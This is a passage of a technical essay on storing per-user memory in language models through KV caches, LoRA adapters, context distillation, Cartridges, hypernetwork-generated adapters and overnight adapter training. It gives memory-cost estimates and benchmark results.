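The KV cache weakens the argument for shared weights, because each user's conversation is different and needs its own cache. Zhu and colleagues point out that batching doesn't help attention during decoding, since the GPU must read a separate cache for every request. In Qwen3-8B, the developer's full day already takes up 8.8 GB of private cache, so another 16.4 GB for a private copy of the weights isn't obviously too much.

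The table compares one H200 serving Qwen3-8B from shared weights with the same chip serving each user from private weights. It assumes that the chip's memory is full and that reading the memory accounts for all the running time.

| Length of each conversation | Users at once, shared weights | Users at once, private weights | Total tokens per second, shared | Total tokens per second, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
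| 2,000 tokens | 422 | 8 | 14,400 | 290 |
| 60,000 tokens | 14 | 5 | 480 | 190 |

Sharing the weights produces 50 times as many tokens when chats are short, but only 2.5 times as many by the end of the developer's day, because the chip then spends most of its time reading caches. A provider that serves a small model to people with long conversations therefore gains much less from sharing than the textbook argument implies.

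The objection is much weaker for large models. According to its configuration file on Hugging Face, Kimi K2.5 compresses each token's keys and values into 512 numbers per layer, plus 64 for the token's position. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that is 70 KB per token and 4.2 GB for the developer's day. The developer's private weights would be about 140 times as large as the day's cache. A server with eight H200s could hold private weights for only one developer, but the same server could hold the shared weights and a full day's cache for each of 125 developers.

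In newer models, the weights are even larger relative to the cache for one conversation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 53 MB for the same conversation, while its main network would take up 276 GB even at half a byte per weight, over 5,000 times as much. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, that model has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2.5, but only 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) explains that compressed caches and expert models go together because a smaller cache leaves room for the large batches that expert models need. Zhu and colleagues enlarge the batch by putting attention and the caches on one group of GPUs and the experts on another, so that each expert processes requests from several attention GPUs together. Their system produced up to 1.9 times as many tokens per GPU as the best existing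 systems.

### Adapters keep the shared reading

If one shared model learned from everyone, the provider wouldn't need to store separate weights for each user. But the model could leak the address of the developer's Redis server to other users, and the developer would have to trust a model trained partly by strangers, some of them hostile. Adapters avoid these risks without a full copy of the weights for each user. Like a KV cache, an adapter belongs to one user and takes up a modest amount of memory.

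A rank-16 adapter for the four attention matrices in each layer of Qwen3-8B takes up about 31 MB, roughly a five-hundredth of the model's size. In the configuration Qwen publishes, the query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, and the key and value matrices are 4,096 by 1,024. The adapter therefore has 425,984 numbers per layer, or 15.3 million over 36 layers, at 2 bytes each. A million adapters would fit in 31 terabytes. Training one takes 245 MB of memory at 16 bytes per number, plus the memory for the frozen model, which several training runs could share.

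To use many adapters in one batch, the program takes advantage of the fact that an adapter only adds something to the original matrix. With a token's numbers written as a row x, which reverses the order of A and B in the formula given earlier, the output is

x(W + AB) = xW + (xA)B

All users share W, so the program computes xW for the whole batch with one reading of W. It then multiplies each user's x by that user's A, which gives 16 numbers, and multiplies those by the same user's B. For the query and output matrices, this takes less than 1% as many multiplications as xW. Multiplying A by B first would produce another full-sized matrix for every user.

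*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the adapter part can't join the big multiplication because each user's A and B are different. *Scute* (2026), a paper on a system for serving several kinds of adapters, adds that memory speed limits this part too, and that the GPU must read each different adapter in a batch separately. An adapter therefore acts like a little extra context. In Qwen3-8B, a 31 MB adapter takes as much memory as the cache of 208 tokens. If every user in the table above had an adapter, the H200 would have room for 382 short chats instead of 422 and would produce about 9% fewer tokens. With the 60,000-token conversations, it would still serve 14 users at almost the same speed.

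### What the serving systems measured

Two systems from 2023 showed that one copy of the weights can serve many adapters in practice. One of them, *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023), ran a seven-billion-weight Llama model on one A100 GPU, with requests and answers of up to 512 tokens each. It completed 8.05 requests a second with five rank-8 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Throughput stops falling after about a hundred adapters, because each batch can use only a limited number and the rest wait in the server's main memory. When Sheng, Cao and colleagues instead merged each adapter into its own copy of the model, five copies completed 2.04 requests a second and a hundred didn't fit in memory. Merging was faster only with a single adapter.

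Chen and colleagues, who developed Punica at the same time, reported 12 times the throughput of existing systems, with an extra 2 milliseconds per token. They also found that a batch ran almost as fast when every user had a different adapter as when they all shared one. Loading an adapter from main memory took about 2 milliseconds and each GPU step took around 30, so a new user's adapter could load while the previous step was still running.

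By November 2026, *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) had compared 62 papers on the subject. Later systems had to handle complications that the early experiments left out, such as adapters of different sizes. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that the usual programs plan each batch around its largest adapter. When rank-8 and rank-128 requests shared a GPU, the slowest 5% of the rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than they would have on a GPU serving only rank-8 requests. By grouping adapters of similar rank and moving them between servers as demand changed, the researchers got up to twice the throughput, or met the same speed targets with up to 50% fewer GPUs. A provider of personal adapters could avoid most of the problem by giving every user an adapter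 of the same rank.

The same researchers studied a week of traffic in October 2025 at a firm they call Company X, which had over a thousand adapters in service. For one popular model, the top five adapters received more than 70% of the requests. The firm can merge each of those five into its own copy of the model and run that copy on separate servers. Requests for personal adapters would not be concentrated in this way, since the developer and a million others would each send only a few.

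That makes loading more important, and it can take much longer than Punica's 2 milliseconds. *MinT* (2026) describes a system with a catalogue of a million adapters and reports tests on four GPUs with a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, using adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. In a test with 64 requests, 95% of the answers arrived within 21 seconds when the adapters were already loaded, and within 200 seconds when they had to come from storage. The software loaded missing adapters one after another, and with 16 of them the delays climbed from 1.4 seconds to 23.3, or about 1.5 seconds per adapter. Most of this delay comes from queueing, not from a limit of the hardware. MinT avoids it by loading new adapters before making them available to users. This would suit adapters trained overnight, as long as the provider can predict which users will log in the next morning.

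Adapters also have less of an advantage in mixture-of-experts models, where every expert may need its own pair of matrices. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how the number of pairs grows with the product of the numbers of adapters, layers and experts, and moves them to separate servers. For Kimi K2.5, a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices alone would take up about 120 MB. On all the routed experts it would take up 20 GB, as much as the cache for nearly five of the developer's days. That is no longer comparable to a little extra context, so a provider would have to use a much lower rank or leave the experts without adapters.

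OpenAI's prices suggest that the overhead of serving fine-tuned models is manageable. In 2024 it charged 1.5 times the normal price per token for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and twice the normal price for those of the smaller GPT-4o mini. OpenAI doesn't publish how it serves these models, and the surcharge includes any profit it makes on them. But it could hardly have sold access by the token at those prices if every customer had needed a separate, mostly idle copy of the model.

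### What adapters still cost

An adapter changes the keys and values that the model computes, so a cache made with one adapter is generally useless with another. Without adapters, a provider can process its standard instructions once and reuse the cache for everybody. With personal adapters, each user would need a separate cache, which for 10,000 tokens of instructions in Qwen3-8B takes 1.5 GB, nearly 50 times the size of the adapter. Updating an adapter also makes that user's saved caches obsolete. If the developer's adapter changes overnight and yesterday's conversation has to stay in the context, the model must process that conversation again in the morning.

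Replacing the base model is more disruptive. The numbers in A and B are corrections to one particular W. A new model has different weights and often matrices of a different shape, so the old adapter is useless and the provider has to train another on the original conversations. One pass of adapter training over six months of the developer's conversations (7.5 million tokens), at about 28 billion operations per token, would take a GPU about nine minutes and cost 29 cents. For a million users, each upgrade would cost roughly $290,000, a small sum for a company that can afford to train a new base model. With 32 billion active weights instead of Qwen3-8B's, it would cost about $1.3 million. Real training methods may need several passes, or practice questions that a model writes from each conversation, and either could multiply the cost by ten or more.

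Retraining may raise bigger problems than its cost. The provider must have kept the conversations, so it loses one advantage of learning in the weights, which is being able to delete the text. It must also check that a million new adapters work as well as the old ones, although no person can look at them all. It could instead keep the old base model running for people who don't want to switch, but then it must store two sets of weights and split its users between two batches.

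An inactive user's adapter takes up 31 MB of storage, whereas a private copy of the whole model would take up 16.4 GB, or 600 GB for Kimi K2.5. The provider can also put off retraining the adapter until the user returns, but the user's first session back would then run without it.

Capacity is harder to judge. The 31 MB adapter is as large as the plain text of about six months of the developer's conversations, but training doesn't fill those bytes as neatly as saving a file does, and nobody can tell from an adapter's size how many port numbers it will hold. Extending the adapter to Qwen3-8B's feed-forward matrices would bring it to 87 MB, which is still small, although every extra megabyte has to be read for every token.

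*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) argues that private adapters learn and store much the same patterns. Its method, LINEUP, instead puts those patterns into shared weights and keeps only 16 bytes per user. On a news-classification task, LINEUP needs less total storage than one private-adapter method once there are at least 17 users, and less than another once there are at least 95. This suits a preference like snake_case, which many users want and a few numbers can switch on. It is much less useful for the facts of a particular project, because 16 bytes leave hardly any room for them and other users have no reason to share them.

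### A constantly training model for each customer

Because adapters preserve batching, the first products marketed as continual learning will probably update an adapter, or some other small part of the model, and leave at least 99% of the weights unchanged. The start-up Engram already does roughly this, although its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe a more ambitious goal. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, they imagine a world in which everyone has their own model that is always training. Lin argues that much of what people want a model to learn is private, or conflicts with what other people want, and so doesn't belong in a shared model.

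Engram trains one model per team, mostly by adding small adapters of various types to a shared base model. It works with companies such as Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. Biderman said that Engram could also train models for individuals, but that teams have more material and collect it with more discipline. Team adapters are also more efficient to serve than individual ones, since an adapter shared by twenty colleagues has to be read only once for all of them. Engram needs access to the weights, so open models are the easiest for it to work with.

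The founders have a product to sell, and some of their figures deserve caution. Biderman said, without giving measurements, that a model trained on a team's knowledge can answer in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000, because it doesn't have to search and reread files. If the 100,000 tokens are text that the model has already processed, they cost two cents at the cached price of Claude Fable 5.2, so the saving in money is smaller than the token counts suggest. When the interviewer asked whether caching already solves the problem, Lin agreed that it does to some extent. But she said that a model with the knowledge in its weights can make a connection nobody asked it to look for, such as noticing that a colleague's project is related to an older one.

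Biderman also put the KV cache for a single Wikipedia article at 80 GB, compared with about 100 GB for the weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which store much of the internet. He is right that a cache takes far more memory for the same amount of text, but 80 GB is much too high. An article of a few tens of kilobytes has around 10,000 tokens, which would take up about 3 GB in that model and 9 MB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Engram hopes to make what it loads a thousand times smaller by doing computation on it beforehand. Model designers have already achieved much of that reduction by compressing the cache.

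Full private weights could still make economic sense for a customer whose own requests can fill a batch. In his lecture for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope estimated that a model as sparse as DeepSeek V3 needs at least 2,000 to 3,000 simultaneous requests to be efficient. At 2,000, a system produces about 128,000 tokens a second, which he recalled was a thousandth of the traffic Google had announced for Gemini. Beyond that batch size, adding users hardly lowers the cost per token, so a customer with enough traffic would lose little by leaving the shared model.

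Few customers have that much. At 20 milliseconds per token, the developer would occupy one of the 2,000 places for at most 20 minutes a day, so filling all the places through an eight-hour working day would take 48,000 such developers. Agents could change this quickly. Biderman expects each person's work to generate tens of millions of tokens a day before long. If a model had to write ten million a day for every employee, a company of about 300 would be enough. A single user could also fill a batch with many agents working on one problem. The agents could all run on the same full set of weights, and the provider could keep updating those weights while they worked.

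## Training a model to answer as if it still had the text in front of it

Serving a personal adapter takes few resources, but training must first put the developer's remark into it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the conversation makes the model more likely to write sentences like the remark, whereas the developer wants a model that acts on it. Context distillation trains for this directly. The teacher is the model with the text in its context, and the student is the same model without it. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

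### Measuring the gap between teacher and student

Let c be the day's conversation and x a new request, such as "write a function that loads the user table". The teacher writes an answer y, and the training program adds up how far the two models' predictions differ at each token of it:

loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p′(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here p is the teacher, whose weights stay frozen, and p′ is the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, runs over every token w that could come next:

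KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / p′(w) )

It is zero when the two models agree and large when the student finds a token improbable that the teacher expects. With invented numbers, and treating each function name as a single token, the naming rule might look like this:

| Next token after "def" | Teacher, with the remark | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| load_users | 90% | 30% | 80% |
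| loadUsers | 5% | 60% | 12% |
| Anything else | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Divergence from the teacher | 0 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

The gradient for each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. The first step therefore raises the score of load_users in proportion to 0.60 and lowers the score of loadUsers in proportion to 0.55. The remark makes no difference at the brackets and colons, so the two models already give them nearly the same probabilities and the gradient there is close to zero.

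The port number produces a larger gap. Redis normally listens on port 6379, so a student that hasn't been given the remark predicts a 7 where the teacher predicts an 8. If the teacher gives the 8 a probability of 98% and the student gives it 2%, the divergence at that digit is about 3.8. But the gap appears only if a request leads the teacher to write the port number. A model usually generates the requests from the text, and much of the method's success depends on which requests it generates.

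### From a standing prompt to new instructions

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A long prompt made their model more helpful, honest and harmless, but it took up space in the context window and used computation every time. They trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, using general text instead of questions about the prompt. People who talked to the distilled model noticed a small loss of quality compared with the prompted one. The researchers also suggested repeating the process, which they likened to "loading the model with a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

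In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) applied the method to task instructions. Their teacher, a model with 11 billion weights, saw a description of a task and four examples, while the student saw only the input. Training raised the student's score for word overlap with the correct answer from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. This closed about three quarters of the gap between them, and the student processed one eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

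They also tested whether a second round of distillation can replace what the student learned in the first, which the developer would need if the team moved Redis to another port. The student first learned to perform each of four tasks from its number alone. The researchers then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. The student reached 70% accuracy under the new numbering, compared with 81% for a teacher that could read the instructions. This worked properly only when every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks. Otherwise the student recognised the task from its input and largely ignored the number, so it still scored 61% when the number was wrong.

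### Cartridges replace a long cache with a short trained one

The student can have the same weights as the teacher and differ only in its KV cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) freezes the whole model and trains a small cache to replace the full one. This small cache, called a cartridge, has a fixed number of key-value pairs per layer. A cartridge with 2,048 pairs per layer takes up as much memory as an ordinary cache for 2,048 tokens, and it starts as the cache of the document's first 2,048 tokens. Gradient steps then change the keys and values directly, so after training they no longer correspond to any text.

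The obvious training data is the document itself. A cartridge trained to predict the document's next token memorised it almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model then answered other kinds of questions badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced this with a procedure they call self-study:

1. The program takes a piece of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and puts it in the model's context.
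2. It picks one of five kinds of general instruction, which ask for a question, a summary, a restructuring of the information, a practical use or something creative.
3. The model writes a message in response, and a second copy of the model answers it with the same piece in its context.
4. The program removes the piece and trains the cartridge until the model's predictions for this exchange match those it made with the piece in view.

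Each exchange needs only one piece of the document, so the document can be longer than the context window. The researchers trained a cartridge for an eight-billion-weight Llama model, whose window holds 128,000 tokens, on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers. With the cartridge, the model translated as well as it did when it read a 60,000-token version that people had cut down to the relevant parts.

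Both the variety of instructions and the distillation loss helped. The translation test measures how much the output overlaps with a reference translation in short sequences of characters. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0. On the same synthetic conversations, training the model to match the teacher's probabilities gave a score of 33.5, compared with 24.9 for ordinary next-token training.

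Eyuboglu and colleagues report that, averaged over their tests, their method matched the quality of the full context with 38.6 times less memory and up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory reduction varied widely between tests. It was up to tenfold on LongHealth, which measures the accuracy of answers to questions about medical records. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, it was up to a hundredfold, but the researchers measured only the probability the model assigned to the reference answers. For exact facts such as a port number, tenfold is the safer expectation.

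Like a model's weights, a cartridge comes from training, so the provider can't correct a detail such as the port by editing a line of text. But the model uses it like any other KV cache, so existing serving programs can load a different one for each user. They can still read the weights once for all users, and they avoid the extra multiplications that adapters need.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters of similar size with self-study. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges it fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%, probably because the model can give little attention weight to a cartridge's entries when they are irrelevant to the question, whereas an adapter changes the calculation for every token. These adapters were far larger than the 31 MB one for Qwen3-8B, so a small personal adapter might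 do less harm.

Two cartridges can work together without further training. Given cartridges for two companies' annual reports, one after the other, the model handled questions about the two companies better than with either cartridge alone. This test, too, measured the probability of reference answers, and full context was a weak baseline because the two reports together didn't fit in the window. A team could combine a cartridge for its codebase with one for a developer's conversations.

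Training a cartridge as good as full context for the eight-billion-weight Llama model takes about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs, which costs $8 at $2 per GPU-hour. At the average saving, the developer's 60,000-token day in Qwen3-8B would shrink from 8.8 GB to about 230 MB, and an H200 could hold more than 500 such caches instead of 14. If the GPU is always full, the price of a million output tokens would fall from about $1.16 to 3 cents. To recover the $8, the developer would have to generate about seven million tokens about that day's conversation, which would take almost four months at the usual rate. A cartridge for a manual that thousands of customers ask about would recover its training cost quickly. Eyuboglu and colleagues acknowledge that their code is unoptimised and suggest training at night, when GPUs are idle.

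### Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA produce adapters in one pass

Half an hour is too long if the developer expects the model to know the port in the next conversation. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI avoids training for each text by training a second network in advance, called a hypernetwork, that produces an adapter for the model.

Its earlier version, *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), starts from a short description of a task. According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, the researchers trained it on 479 tasks, each with a description and 128 worked examples. Another model turns the description into a list of numbers, which the hypernetwork uses to produce an adapter for Mistral-7B. Training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the adapted model answers the examples correctly. On ten benchmarks, Mistral-7B averaged 55.8% with a plain prompt, 60.6% with the description in its prompt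 and 67.7% with the generated adapter. One adapter trained on all 479 tasks reached 66.3%, so most of the gain came from the training tasks rather than from fitting an adapter to each description. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* reports that vague descriptions and unfamiliar tasks lower the scores.

*SHINE* (2026), which presents a rival hypernetwork, points out that this kind of adapter changes a model's style or brings out abilities it already has. Putting new facts into the weights is harder. Text-to-LoRA might suit a description such as "write Python with snake_case names", but it would not suit a fact such as the port of one team's Redis server.

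*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) took on the harder task of turning a whole document into adapters. The frozen model first reads the document, and the program saves the numbers each layer computes for every token. For each layer, the hypernetwork uses attention with eight learned queries to condense these numbers into eight vectors. It turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B, and the resulting A and B form a rank-8 adapter for one of the layer's matrices. It splits documents longer than 8,000 tokens into chunks and stacks the chunks' adapters, so three chunks give rank 24.

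Training uses the context distillation loss, but the gradient steps change the hypernetwork's 309 million weights instead of any single adapter. The researchers took about 3.2 million short texts, most of them from the web, and had a model write ten questions about each web text. Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-weight Google model, answered with the text in its context. The hypernetwork was trained to produce adapters that made the same model give those answers without the text. This took five days on eight H200s, or about $1,900 at $2 per GPU-hour, and afterwards adapting the model to a new document costs almost nothing. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, Charakorn and colleagues described a larger training set of 20 million texts with five questions each.

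On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the model's score with the passage in its context. The table compares Doc-to-LoRA on longer documents with ordinary context distillation, which trains a separate adapter for each document on 25 generated questions. The table's percentages are shares of the model's score with the document, or as much of it as fit, in its context.

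| Benchmark | Doc-to-LoRA | Time per document | Ordinary distillation | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 86% | 0.2 seconds | 75% | 465 seconds |
| MultiFieldQA | 48% | 0.2 seconds | 53% | 431 seconds |
| QASPER | 53% | 0.2 seconds | 48% | 410 seconds |

The speed is remarkable, but on two of the three benchmarks the adapter preserved only about half the benefit of having the text in context. With Mistral-7B as the base model, none of the methods that store long documents in weights did much better than the model did without the document, and the researchers don't know why.

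A separate test resembles the task of recalling the developer's port number. The researchers hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in filler text and used a hypernetwork to turn the full text into an adapter. With the adapter, the model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times its context window. But they had trained this hypernetwork only for this task, always with the same question, so it could learn to look for one kind of sentence and discard the rest. A conversation about software can contain hundreds of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which one the developer will ask about.

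Charakorn and colleagues also found that the adapters interfere with answering unrelated questions. They turned the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into an adapter and asked SQuAD questions without the passages. The score fell from 0.201 to 0.096, while it was 0.211 with ordinary distillation. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every training question was. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this.

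For Qwen3-8B, an adapter built this way for the developer's day would have rank 64 and take up about 75 MB. The adapter grows by roughly 1.2 KB per token of text, compared with 147 KB per token for the model's cache. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's long-range cache takes up only 0.9 KB per token, so an adapter would save little memory for a model designed for compact caches.

The hypernetwork's bigger advantage is that the text can remain the master copy. As *vSFT* (2026) explains, users can store and edit adapters as ordinary language and generate the weights only when they need them. If the team moves Redis, the developer changes one line and has a new adapter in under a second. Other researchers have extended the idea to code repositories and agent skills. Each new base model still requires another expensive training run to produce a new hypernetwork, though one run serves every user.

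### What the student can and cannot learn

Distillation copies the teacher's behaviour, including its mistakes. In the example above, the teacher wrote loadUsers 5% of the time despite the rule, and a perfect student would do the same. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) lists this as a drawback of the method, since in theory the student can at best match the original model with its prompt. If the assistant can't work out from twenty failed test runs why the tests fail, distilling those runs won't teach it the reason.

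Snell and colleagues found one exception when they distilled several sets of examples that didn't fit in one context window together. The student could outperform every individual teacher, because no teacher had seen all the examples. The student can also become the next teacher and read new text, so knowledge accumulates over several rounds. This is the simplest form of the loop in which a model learns in context and is then trained to store the result in its weights. But each round adds only what the model can do with the new text, and it passes on any errors from the round before.

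The student usually falls well short of the full-context score because it is trained only on the questions that somebody sampled. Charakorn and colleagues measured this on a hundred SQuAD passages. Ordinary distillation retained 51% of the full-context score with 20 generated questions per passage and 65% with 100, which took more than ten minutes per passage. When they trained on the actual test question, the figure was 99%. An adapter can evidently hold any one of these answers, but it is hard to prepare it for questions that were not in its training data.

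*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. On two sets of questions that require combining several passages, the model scored 7.0 out of 100 without the passages, 23.4 with an adapter distilled from them and 46.7 with the passages in context. On eight other datasets, the averages were 11.6, 30.1 and 42.5. Yan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two further adapters. One helps the teacher write better material, and the other helps the student use what the document's adapter contains. Both are rewarded when the student answers correctly.

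This raised the averages to 44.2 and 47.8, and the second is higher than the score with the text in context. The result is consistent with the limit on distillation, because the correct answers add information that the original teacher didn't have. Text-to-LoRA outperformed its own prompt for the same reason. Methods that give the teacher a demonstration or a hint about a mistake also add outside information.

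Part of the improvement probably has little to do with memory. Yan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens and gave a reward of −2 to any that had not reached an answer. In one of their two training schedules, the student's average reward started at −0.86, which is possible only if at least 43% of its responses received this penalty. Much of what it first learned must have been how to finish in time. The model with the text in its context received no such training, so the comparison favours the adapters.

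If each document has its own adapter, the software again has to search for the right one. When it had to do this, the better of the two versions lost 3.4 points on average across the eight datasets. On QASPER, where the search found the right paper only 32% of the time, that version's score dropped from 41.3 to 24.1. With one adapter per day of conversation, the developer's naming rule would be as hard to find as it is in a searchable store.

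LoCoMo, a dataset of long conversations spread over many sessions, is the closest match to the developer's case. Yan and colleagues used 1,136 synthetic questions for each conversation of about 23,500 tokens, or one for every 21 tokens. At that rate, the developer's 30-token remark would get one or two questions. If one of them asks which naming style the project uses, the student may learn to state the rule without following it. The training data should therefore also include requests to write functions, along with unrelated requests that the teacher answers as if the remark weren't there. Writing the adapter took between 11 and 14 minutes per LoCoMo conversation, so the developer's 60,000 tokens would take about half an hour.

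## Writing each day's conversations into a personal adapter overnight

Context distillation copies a model's behaviour without listing what the text contained. A more direct approach is to list the facts in a conversation, write practice dialogues about each one and fine-tune an adapter on those dialogues in the ordinary way. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, tested this on software conversations much like the developer's. During the day, the assistant would keep the conversation in its context window. Overnight, a program would train the adapter, a step the researchers call consolidation. The next morning, the developer would start with an empty window and a model that had learned from the day before.

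### From one fact to 20 dialogues

One of their examples is a Redis server that a project uses to limit each internet address to 100 requests a minute. The fact goes through three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, reads the conversation three times and lists the facts worth keeping. The Redis server becomes a sentence with its address, its port, the limit and the two commands that enforce it. A program merges the three lists and removes entries with the same name.
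2. The same model writes 20 short dialogues about the fact, each with one question and one answer. In one of them, the user asks where the project does its rate limiting and the assistant gives the details. Others set a task, describe a situation or ask how to do something.
3. A training program fine-tunes a rank-16 adapter on all the dialogues, going through them eight times. The adapter changes the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, an older relative of Qwen3-8B.

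The same fact often appears in the three readings under different names, so most facts end up with 40 to 60 dialogues. An average run used about 920 listed facts and 18,000 dialogues, drawn from four conversations of roughly 60,000 tokens each. At 100 tokens per dialogue, the practice material would total 1.8 million tokens, seven or eight times the length of the conversations. With eight dialogues per gradient step, a run takes about 18,000 steps.

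Dennis and colleagues distinguish three types of information: preferences, such as snake_case function names; project facts, such as a server's address; and corrections, which record a mistake the model made and how to avoid it. In the dialogues about a correction, the assistant does the task correctly from the start.

Their example of a correction shows how the method can go wrong. The extracted fact, that the function hmac.new does not exist in Python's standard library, is false. The function exists and is the usual way to compute an HMAC, a type of keyed checksum. The pipeline still wrote dialogues that steer the model towards another function, and the researchers give the same false claim as an example of what their test questions cover. A developer who found this claim in a notes file could delete it, but would notice it in an adapter only when the assistant kept avoiding a function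 that works.

### Why each fact needs many wordings

The reason for writing so many dialogues is that a model can store a fact without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, covering date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with questions about the other half.

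Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when they were trained on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order. Repetition alone didn't help. A larger model trained on the same biographies 1,350 times still couldn't answer most of the questions.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal numbers at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on a single wording, the classifier could almost never predict the employer until just before the text named it. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences about birth and education, but a question supplies only the person's name. When the model had been trained on varied wordings, the classifier could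 predict nearly all the details early in the biography, before they appeared in the text. Models trained on a single wording did get about a third of the birth dates right, which fits this explanation because the birth date always came straight after the name.

A model fine-tuned on the developer's transcript might therefore complete the morning's sentence about Redis but fail when asked at noon to connect to the server. The 20 dialogues present the fact in different ways, so that the model links the port to the server itself.

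Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch, and Dennis and colleagues assume the result carries over to adapters on a finished model. They don't report a test with fewer than 20 dialogues, so fewer may be enough. In the biography experiments, varied texts about some people improved answers about people with only one biography. If that holds for adapters, a program could write many dialogues for some facts and a few for the rest.

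### What survives compaction and what survives training

For the test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten software conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and 1,146 questions about them. In the compaction condition, the researchers replaced each conversation with a summary a sixth as long, then added a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens on the same project. They repeated this twice more, each time summarising everything so far, and then asked the questions about the original conversation. They trained the adapter on facts from all four conversations and asked it the same questions without any context.

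| Type of question | No context | After three compactions | Adapter, no context | Original conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (184) | 31.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Corrections (154) | 9.1% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Project facts (808) | 7.7% | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| All (1,146) | 11.8% | 36.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

The adapter closed about seven eighths of the gap between no context and full context. It did best on preferences, where its small lead over full context is within the margin of error. The last column also shows that even a small model can find most project facts in 60,000 tokens of conversation.

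Most of the drop in accuracy from compaction came in the first round, when accuracy fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. It fell only another 6.4 points over the next two rounds. If each summary had shortened everything equally, fewer than 300 tokens of the original conversation would have remained after three rounds, far too few to hold about 115 test facts. Either the summaries must have shortened the older facts less than the newer text, or the later conversations must have mentioned some of those facts again.

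These figures measure how much a summary loses, but not how often the loss would affect a developer. The 6:1 ratio comes from a blog post about Claude Code that describes 150,000 tokens shrinking to 25,000. With a million-token window, the first compaction would come after more than three weeks. A coding agent can also look up many project facts again in the code, which the model in this test could not do.

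The experiment also showed that the usual signal for when to stop training can be misleading. The average loss on the reference answers was lowest after three passes and then roughly doubled, which normally means a model is learning its training examples too literally. Yet accuracy kept improving until the eighth pass. A minority of tokens caused this rise in loss. By the twelfth pass, the model gave about a tenth of the tokens in the reference answers a probability below 1 in 100,000. The median loss fell throughout and followed accuracy almost exactly. A provider training a million adapters a night would need a reliable signal for when to stop, because nobody could test each adapter by hand.

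The 80.4% accuracy is probably somewhat inflated. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, selected the facts for training, wrote the test questions and graded the answers, so the questions probably tended to cover the same facts it had selected. The questions also had the same format as the training dialogues. The researchers used the test questions to choose the number of training passes too, although accuracy changed little after the eighth.

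More seriously, they never gave the model the extracted facts as text. If two or three of the 920 entries describe each fact, there are between 300 and 460 separate facts, which at 40 tokens each would fill 12,000 to 18,000 tokens, not much more than one of the compaction summaries. Part of the adapter's advantage may therefore come from the careful extraction of facts, which a notes file could use just as well.

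### Adapters compared with retrieval

The test also left out retrieval, though earlier results had suggested that adapters and retrieval work best together. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which trains an adapter on each user's history. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA.) They tested it with a seven-billion-weight Llama model on the 100 most active users for each of seven tasks. When predicting which tag a user would give a film, the model scored 47.8% without personal information, 60.0% with the adapter, 62.2% with four retrieved examples and 64.5% with both.

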